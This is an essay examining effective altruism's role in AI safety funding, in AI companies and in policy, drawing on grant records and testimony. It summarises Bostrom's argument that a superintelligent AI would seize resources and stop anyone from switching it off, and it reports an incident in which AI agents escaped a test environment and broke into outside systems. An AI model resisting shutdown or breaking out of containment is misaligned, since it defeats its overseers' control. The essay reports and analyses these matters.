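# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety policy in Silicon Valley, Britain and the universities

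## Effective altruism, its turn to AI, and what would count as influence

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time, using evidence and reasoning to decide how. It took shape among philosophers in Oxford around 2009 and first focused on charity for the world's poorest people. From the mid-2010s, its donors and members put growing effort into AI safety, which covers research and policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. People tied to the movement now work in the leading AI companies, in governments and in university groups. Its critics, who in 2026 include senior American officials, credit it with great power over AI policy. Its actual influence is hard to establish because it keeps no membership roll and because several other forces pushed governments the same way at the same time.

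### Origins

Effective altruism's ideas go back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer argued from one principle: if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. For example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. On this principle, distance doesn't matter, so a child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Nor does it matter how many other people could help but don't. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on clothes one does not need.

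Most of the essay concerns whether to give, but the organisations that grew into effective altruism focused on where to give. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the first, GiveWell, in 2007. They belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who had been trying to pick charities in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the private foundations they approached refused to share what they knew, so the two left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began publishing their own research on what charities achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the number of hours in a working life, followed in 2011.

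The two Oxford projects wanted to hire staff and needed a shared legal entity. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The term "effective altruism" soon spread from the organisation to everyone doing similar work.

Effective altruism is a looser idea than Singer's argument. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) defines it as working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the answer to improve the world. He tentatively takes "good" to mean well-being, with everyone's counting equally. He left out any duty to sacrifice, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders in a 2015 survey wanted it left out. The definition doesn't mention a cause either, so someone can accept it and still think AI is a distraction. The turn to AI therefore requires further premises, which people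 inside the movement have argued about ever since.

### How effective altruists choose a cause

The standard test has three parts. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Tractability is whether more money or work would make a difference. Neglectedness is how little others already do, which matters because extra money tends to achieve more in a field that has received little.

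Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates the last of these with two diseases. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about a hundred times as much research money, so research spending per death is roughly twelve times higher for cancer. All else equal, a donor should look at tuberculosis first. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder tied to the movement. It began within GiveWell, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

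*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes Open Philanthropy's three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, for use where a direct estimate is too difficult or too prone to error. AI safety has no equivalent of the randomised trials that support malaria nets, so a donor who ranks it has to rely on the proxies and on judgement. Coefficient Giving now gives much more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability. That favours a cause like AI, where the possible stakes are enormous and nobody can say with confidence what a given grant achieves. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, similarly concludes that effective altruists justified money for AI safety mainly by its potential reward, and much less by its tractability.

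### Malaria nets against extinction

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger version, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future. The argument rests on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability.

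In a hypothetical example, a donor can spend $10 million on either malaria nets or research to reduce the risk of human extinction. If nets save one life for every $4,000, the donor can save 2,500 people. That price is realistic. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that should avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The research would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in a hundred million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 80 lives in expectation, far fewer than the nets. But if humanity, should it survive, will last another thousand centuries with 10 billion people in each, there will be 10 trillion future people, and the research saves 100,000 of them in expectation. That is forty times as many as the nets save, although the research will almost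 certainly make no difference.

| Use of the $10 million | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | – | 2,500 |
| Extinction project, counting only people now alive | 8 billion | 80 |
| Extinction project, counting a thousand safe centuries | 10 trillion | 100,000 |
| Extinction project, with a 20% risk of extinction in every later century | 40 billion | 400 |

Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation with larger figures. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. On the smallest of their three estimates of the number of future lives, 100 trillion, every $100 spent this way does as much good as saving 100 people, while $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 people. They acknowledge that there is no hard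 quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so the 1 per cent figure is a guess.

The longtermist argument depends mainly on two claims, that surviving this century secures the whole of a vast future and that the people in that future count as much as the living. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes the first. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) Averting a catastrophe now only gets humanity to the next century, where it faces danger again. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. If it stays at 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4). That is 40 billion people, which reduces the project's 100,000 expected lives to 400. Counterintuitively, the longtermist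 case for making this century safer is therefore weaker if one expects the world to remain dangerous.

The usual response is to suppose that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which risk falls to a very low level and stays there. That may be true, but it is a forecast about all of later history, and the large number is only as reliable as that forecast. Some philosophers would reject the calculation earlier, either because they see no value in bringing extra happy people into existence or because they distrust tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument survives many changes to its moral assumptions, but they concede that it may depend on how they treat very small probabilities. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, well short of one in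 which the far future settles nearly every choice.

Longtermism is also less necessary to the conclusion than both sides tend to assume. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgement tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent, the catastrophe would kill everyone, and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk, as guessed earlier. Even ignoring future people, the money would then save an expected 800,000 people alive today, compared with 250,000 if it were spent on bed nets. A minister could therefore worry about extinction without having heard of longtermism, so the worry is poor evidence of where the minister got it.

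### How AI came in

Fear of intelligent machines is much older than the movement. Greaves and MacAskill trace the idea that advanced AI could be a turning point in history to the computer pioneers Alan Turing, in 1951, and I. J. Good, in 1966. The idea reached effective altruism through a neighbouring community, the rationalists, who gathered online around the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rao, a blogger who has known many of them for years, dates their start to the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006–07 (*EA Safety*, 2026). The forum LessWrong later became their home. They set out to reason better, often discussing evidence and probability, and many came to share Yudkowsky's belief that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. His organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000.

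The effective altruist and rationalist communities overlap heavily in members and ideas, as AFP reported in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026. They are still separate, since a rationalist may have no interest in fighting malaria or giving away a tenth of their income. Rao deliberately treats both as one "EA formation", and many critics do so without noticing, which credits effective altruism with what Yudkowsky's readers did.

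In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until 2024, published *Superintelligence*. It argues, roughly, that an AI about as capable as a human could design better versions of itself and quickly become far more capable than people. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to seize resources and prevent anyone from stopping it, because both would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could harm people without being hostile to them, because they would be in its way.

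Karnofsky's change of mind shows the book's influence. In 2011, writing for GiveWell, Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Karnofsky agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views but noticed that few people in a position to judge its mission endorsed it. By 2015, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky headed, had reversed its position on both MIRI and AI safety. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained the reversal. Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, had persuaded Karnofsky that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and so that the experts whose silence had counted against MIRI did not exist.

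The largest funder in the movement took up AI on the basis of a book, a letter and a round of informal conversations, and its own staff noted that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from past progress could reliably predict breakthroughs. The bet may have been a good one, but this is far from how GiveWell assesses mosquito nets. The order of events also affects any claim about the movement's influence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and calls effective altruism a heavy influence on the field's course. Both can be true, because people who already feared AI first changed the movement, and the movement's money and recruits then changed the field.

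Many effective altruists never turned to AI, or did so reluctantly. Singer expressed reservations in 2015 about putting extinction risks ahead of poverty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues of "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders drawn to existential risk and the rest of the community. The disagreement was continuing in October 2025, when MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement was at a crossroads and that some members wanted to return to global health and animal welfare. He preferred a third course, widening the work on AI to neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power.

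The money has not all moved to AI either. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has for years received more than AI safety, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Hé lộ 'thế lực bí ẩn' gây ám ảnh ngày tận thế*, a Vietnamese account of an AFP story. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that its grant for nets in Congo was its largest ever, and that it had raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase it called a one-off. Those figures reflect the choices of a few very rich donors and are a poor guide to what thousands of members believe, but they make it hard to treat "effective altruist" as a synonym for someone who fears AI. Olvera (2026), a member, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a complaint about press coverage, that many members, including many who work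 on AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

### Ties and degrees of influence

Claims about the movement's power usually begin with a tie between a person and an organisation, but "tie" can mean very different things. A person has a membership tie if they call themselves an effective altruist, an employment tie if they have worked for one of the movement's organisations, and a funding tie if one of its donors has paid them.

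Membership is the most informative of these and the hardest to pin down. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, and one conference-goer in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) called it "values-based" and "not an identity-based movement". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, but AFP's reporters describe him as a key figure in its early days. He once shared a home with Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Relying on what people call themselves will miss some who share the ideas but avoid the label, as they have had good reason to do since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Relying on other people's labels is worse, because it lets the accuser decide who belongs. Employment, such as Karnofsky's,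 is a matter of record, but it shows only that an employee had contact with the ideas, not how much of them the employee absorbed.

Influence comes in three degrees. The lowest is presence, when people with ties to effective altruism serve as advisers, staff or witnesses. The next is agenda-setting, when their presence changes what others discuss, so that a committee that used to talk about biased algorithms begins to talk about extinction. The highest is decision, when they lead a government or company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

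Staff lists and disclosures can show that people tied to the movement were present. Showing that they changed the agenda requires comparing what officials talked about before and after their involvement, with some evidence of who raised the new subject. Showing that they changed a decision is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement. The best available evidence is drafts that changed after a particular meeting, testimony from people with no reason to flatter or blame the movement, and comparable governments where people tied to it were absent. Presence can also mislead. If donors have paid to train a large share of the specialists in a small field, any ministry that wants specialists will hire some of them, whatever its ministers believe. That is a slow form of influence, and it falls well short of an outside group dictating a law.

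### What else could explain a change of policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months officials everywhere could try a capable AI system for themselves. The release is an obvious explanation, independent of effective altruism, for any later shift in policy. It should also have influenced governments that had no effective altruists near them, so comparing those governments with ones that did is a way to check whether the movement had an effect of its own.

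Scientists outside the movement also raised the alarm. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google and began to warn publicly that AI might escape human control. Politicians normally take such warnings from eminent scientists seriously. Researchers had organised earlier too. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts several thousand AI researchers among the signatories of the 2017 Asilomar principles, and credits the AI community with contributions to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. The scientists' role and the movement's are not cleanly separate, though. The same paper calls a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico a landmark. The Future of Life Institute held it, and MacAskill lists the institute among the organisations that formally endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism.

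AI companies have their own reasons to want AI rules. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned loudly about AI in September 2026. An executive may sincerely believe such a warning and also like rules that a rich company can meet but a small rival can't. Critics disagree about who influences whom. American officials accuse effective altruists of trying to hold the industry back, while Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them. When the movement and a company want the same rule, its passage doesn't show which of them brought it about, so the useful evidence of influence comes from cases in which they wanted different things.

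The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, an October 2026 article in a Stanford student publication, sets out to show that effective altruists coordinated a campaign to slow AI down. It traces former jobs, political donations and grants from person to person back to the movement. But its own chronology suggests a simpler explanation for at least one bill. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, a congressman introduced a bill on emergency shutdown of AI and named that incident as the reason. People tied to the movement may well have had proposals ready when the incident came, which would count as influence over the agenda, but the chain of jobs and grants does not show that they did.

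A British grants programme shows why such a chain is weak evidence of influence by itself. In 2024 Open Philanthropy joined the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in a £5 million programme for research on better ways of conducting and supporting research, a subject with no particular connection to AI. The department houses the government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, so a network map would correctly show a link between Moskovitz's fortune and the ministry in charge of AI. The programme also came too late to have influenced the launch of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023.

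Even when a grant pays for AI work, the recipient's views may have come before the money. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14 million between 2016 and 2023. MIRI's staff warn of extinction, but Yudkowsky had been giving that warning since the 2000s, years before the first grant, so the grants cannot have given them the idea. The money may have helped MIRI hire more staff or reach more people, and the way to find out is to compare its work and audience before and after the first grant.

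## Who paid for AI safety, from grant records

Private donors paid for most of the early work on AI safety. The largest of them, Open Philanthropy, publishes a database of most of its grants, so readers can add up the money and check whether recipients held their views on AI safety before they received grants.

### From refusal to grants

The people who later ran Open Philanthropy took AI seriously years before they funded any work on it. In a June 2010 blog post, GiveWell (2010) said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that so many people laughed the subject off, but concluded that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was not a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute after that.

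In May 2012, a year after declining to recommend a grant, Karnofsky explained the reasons in detail on LessWrong. The institute wanted a theory of how to give a superintelligent machine goals that suit humanity. Even if it produced a seemingly airtight proof and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked it, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster on switching the machine on at more than 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, than as an "agent", which would pick the best action and carry it out. The institute seemed to ignore this distinction, and Karnofsky suspected that its arguments would increase the danger if people accepted them. Karnofsky also rejected the idea that even an infinitesimal chance of success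 justifies a donation when the stakes are so high, and concluded that withholding money was probably better for the institute's own mission than giving it.

Companies have since built agents anyway, and Coefficient Giving now counts their rise among its reasons to hurry. In 2012, though, Karnofsky was puzzled that mainstream computer scientists ignored the institute, and the tool argument suggested an explanation. Perhaps they had a good answer and hadn't bothered to publish it. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, staff were looking into this when they heard about the Future of Life Institute's conference, and they paused the work to attend. The conference and the reception of Bostrom's book helped persuade Karnofsky that the experts had no such answer. By August 2016 Open Philanthropy was paying to launch a research centre at Berkeley.

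The people seeking money did some of the persuading. Open Philanthropy says its understanding came partly from conversations in 2011 with the institute's staff and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute in 2012, reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's critique and accepted that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered. By 2015 he was writing about AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, and in 2026 he still recommends grants there. Open Philanthropy had turned the institute down before hiring him, which counts against the view that it bought the field's opinions.

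### What the grants add up to

Taillandier and colleagues count more than $270 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2023. Their total includes $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $14 million for MIRI, and $211 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley. The $211 million figure is almost certainly wrong, because it would leave about $15 million for all other recipients combined over eight years, and Open Philanthropy gave the field about $46 million in 2023 alone.

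Open Philanthropy's own records point to a tenth as much. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* puts the launch grant at $5,555,550. Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs in 2019 and renewed its support with $11,955,246 in 2021. More money reached the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports its work. Open Philanthropy paid $705,000 that way, mostly for researchers and general support, and later $1,126,160 for computing. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which copies Open Philanthropy's database, lists another $1,050,000 for interns.

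Those six grants total $20.6 million, not counting at least one earlier payment, from July 2017. A misplaced decimal point, turning $21.1 million into $211 million, would explain the discrepancy. With that correction, the centre's share of the $270 million falls from 78 per cent to about 8 per cent. The $270 million total may still be sound. Another count of the database comes to about $336 million, roughly 12 per cent of everything Open Philanthropy had given.

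Its median AI safety grant in that count was $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants account for much of the money. The table shows some of the best-documented ones, including several from 2026.

| Recipient | Type | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI developer, then a nonprofit | $30 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University centre | about $20.6 million since 2016 |
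| MIRI | Independent research institute | $14 million, 2016–2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy nonprofit | about $5.9 million in 2023 |
| Epoch AI | Research group tracking AI progress | $6.9 million in 2023; $68 million over three years from 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Independent technical laboratory | over $70 million over two years from 2026 |
| Resolution | New technical research organisation | $160 million in 2026 |

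The funder has also paid student organisers and policy fellows, whose work later sections describe.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its annual giving for technical research, security and field-building (recruiting and training people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These figures are commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money over two or three years, so the totals overstate what the field is spending now.

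The head of AI safety work at Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for making grants quickly. Very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to grow before other donors' money arrives. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to found an institute. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give away tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of it has to go through a tiny number of advisers. Those advisers' judgement may therefore matter as much as the amount of money available.

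### FTX, Tallinn and the smaller funds

For most of 2022 the movement had another very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He financed the FTX Future Fund, which started in February and by August had awarded about $32 million to AI safety, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's in 2023. Its grants included $5 million for the AI research assistant Elicit, $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell, and $250,000 for a survey on when AI would outperform people.

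FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Many groups that had received money after 11 August had to give it back. Even the $32 million may be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of what it had promised. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Future Fund existed for only nine months, so any lasting effect on policy would have to come from the people and projects it got started.

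Tallinn has been a steadier donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, began in 2019 and had given about $53 million to AI safety by the end of 2023, including about $30 million that year. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, reports that the fund made 89 grants totalling $35 million in 2025. The fund's interest in policy is unusually clear from Tallinn's stated priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches.

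Whether this counts as effective altruist money is debatable, because wealthy donors were funding work on the dangers of AI before effective altruism had much money to give. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI while GiveWell was still refusing to recommend it. The investor Peter Thiel also gave to MIRI early. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, say he was its lead donor when Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

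Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces the Long-Term Future Fund's closure after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000. Many people and organisations in the field got their first funding from it, so its influence may have been larger than its budget suggests.

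### What share these donors paid

The bulletin's estimates for each funder allow a rough calculation of donor funding, which excludes government spending and what companies spend on their own staff.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
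| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Smaller funds | $29 million | 5% | $63 million | 4% |

Coefficient Giving, Longview and Tallinn's fund together supplied about 89 per cent of the money in 2025 and should supply about 77 per cent in 2026. Without Tallinn's fund, those shares fall to 83 and 75 per cent. The figures behind these shares are often guesses. Two small funds have only one annual figure, which the table uses for both years. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and some money is counted twice because one fund gave it to another. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of the bulletin's $400 million barely changes the result.

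In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice the total of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023 on the higher count. Shares of funding that omit this one donation make Open Philanthropy look more dominant than it was.

Donors also outspent companies in the field's early years. In 2023, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund together gave about $76 million. By a rough estimate for the same period, the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, cost $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). That figure is the likely number of safety staff multiplied by twice their salary, to allow for computers, offices and other costs.

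Governments could outspend the donors when they chose to. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million, or about $127 million, for its new AI taskforce. That was more than the two donors gave in the whole year, although the taskforce could take longer than a year to spend it. The American National Science Foundation planned a smaller sum, $20 million in AI safety research grants over two years, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. This private contribution to a public programme is better evidence of influence over a government's agenda than most funding ties provide.

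Companies have probably caught up with donors since. Anthropic had 164 employees when the 2023 estimate was made and has about 5,300 now. If the same proportion of them work on safety at the same cost per head, Anthropic alone would be spending between $200 million and $1 billion a year. This extrapolation could be far off, but it is no longer clear that donors pay for more safety research than companies do.

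### Project Tailwind and Anthropic's new fortunes

Coefficient Giving says AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. In September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. It employs talent scouts and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders work at the companies that build the most capable AI models.

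Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The pledged equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Spread over twenty years, that would be $5.6 billion a year. A fifth of that annual sum would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

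Anthropic and its staff have promised further donations. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch: about $80 billion in shares for a company fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in matching shares from the company. Anthropic gives three shares for every one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for every one donated by newer staff.

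No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. The pledges let donors choose their own causes, and the company fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to groups tied to effective altruism and AI safety. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that people who think they know better than everyone else will decide where these fortunes go. That is a fair worry about concentrated wealth, but this wealth is still pledges and unsold shares, so it can't explain any policy governments have already adopted.

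### Whether the money changed anyone's mind

The dates suggest a selection effect, in which Open Philanthropy mostly chose people who already agreed with it. Russell, like MIRI's staff, was worried before the money came. He co-wrote an article about superintelligent machines with the physicist Stephen Hawking in April 2014, more than two years before the first grant to the Berkeley centre.

Selection can still reshape a field. One computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that working on AI safety would have meant losing the lab's funding and supporting fewer students, so the professor avoided it. A donor who replaces that funding changes what the professor can afford to study, even if the professor's opinions stay the same. In the same interviews, a graduate student said that the case for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but that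 thinking about the moral importance of future people won him over. Effective altruism influenced him through an argument, which a grants database would not record.

Funders can also narrow a field without persuading anybody, by deciding which organisations exist. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks are missing, and it urges favoured grantees to submit bigger plans. Campos and Schiff relay the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they partly blame on the rationalists' habits of thought. One funder supplies more than half the donations, which probably makes the problem worse because a researcher with an unfashionable idea has few other places to apply for money.

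Grantees sometimes act independently of their funders. MIRI accepted grants from a funder whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, and it is now gathering signatures for a march on Washington. The funder can also end its support. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a final grant of $1.87 million from the same funder to the Center for AI Safety, enough for about a year of running costs. Groups that depend on one donor have reason to consider that risk, so open disagreement from the most dependent groups would be the strongest evidence of independence. A stricter test would compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out, and see whether their views diverged. The public database can't support that comparison because it lists only successful applicants.

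The funders say they would welcome other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had always meant Coefficient Giving's research to be available to others. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other organisations and approaches: "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." Coefficient Giving's share of donations is expected to fall from 72 to 56 per cent in a year, which supports Berger's expectation. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and the Anthropic donors' wealth is stock in Anthropic. If they become the main alternative to Coefficient Giving, AI safety will have more donors, but a larger share of its income will depend on the success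 of the companies it is meant to make safe.

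## Effective altruists in the AI companies, from filings and testimony

Donors can fund safety research, but AI companies decide how carefully to build their systems. People with ties to effective altruism have worked at three of the leading companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan and Forlini trace this to the beliefs that AI could do humanity enormous good and that it may well destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient. Anyone who holds both beliefs has a reason to work where the most capable systems are built. The ties are weakest at DeepMind, while Anthropic's founders have family ties to the movement.

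### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders took the dangers of AI seriously before effective altruists did. Shane Legg, who started the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence two years earlier. Tallinn, who worried that AI could cause human extinction, invested early and advised the company. Any influence his shares gave him ended in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. Tallinn had become interested in the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, so his investment is better evidence of the rationalists' influence than of effective altruism's.

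The company later built a team to study the safety of advanced AI. One of its researchers, Victoria Krakovna, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 Legg and another DeepMind researcher, Jan Leike, worked with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, to publish a way to train AI on human preferences. People pick the better of two examples of a system's behaviour. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that model predicts people will prefer.

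The method began as safety research on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It later became a standard step in turning language models into usable chatbots, including ChatGPT. It had a large effect on the industry, but did more to speed it up than to restrain it. Given Legg's thesis, DeepMind would probably have had a safety team even without effective altruism.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the $30 million grant as $10 million a year for three years. It mentions no repayment, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also lists the money as a grant, though Politico later called it a loan. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance.

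Open Philanthropy cared more about the seat than about what the money would buy. It thought AI might transform the world within 20 years and that, if it did, a few leading companies would matter far more than organisations that only study the risks, so it wanted to be close to one of those companies. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

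OpenAI at first stressed that everyone should have access to AI, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. OpenAI had moved towards Open Philanthropy's view before the grant, so Karnofsky's time on the board can't explain the change.

Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Christiano and her brother Dario. Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy funded, and both also advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships itself. It had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the companies most worth approaching.

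Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's actions. There is little public evidence on whether it did. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the movement's main forum, a commenter who had talked with Karnofsky about it wrote that Karnofsky had kept raising safety and governance with OpenAI's other leaders and urged them to spend time on both. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director changed. On that account, the seat gave Karnofsky some influence over the agenda, but no specific decision can be attributed to it.

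Critics ask instead whether the grant helped OpenAI grow. The same commenter thought OpenAI was effectively certain to have started without it, and would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner. Others replied that AI research at the time was a gamble, and that each extra experiment gave another chance of a breakthrough. OpenAI's first donors had pledged up to $1 billion, but OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The $30 million grant was therefore more than a fifth of its donations.

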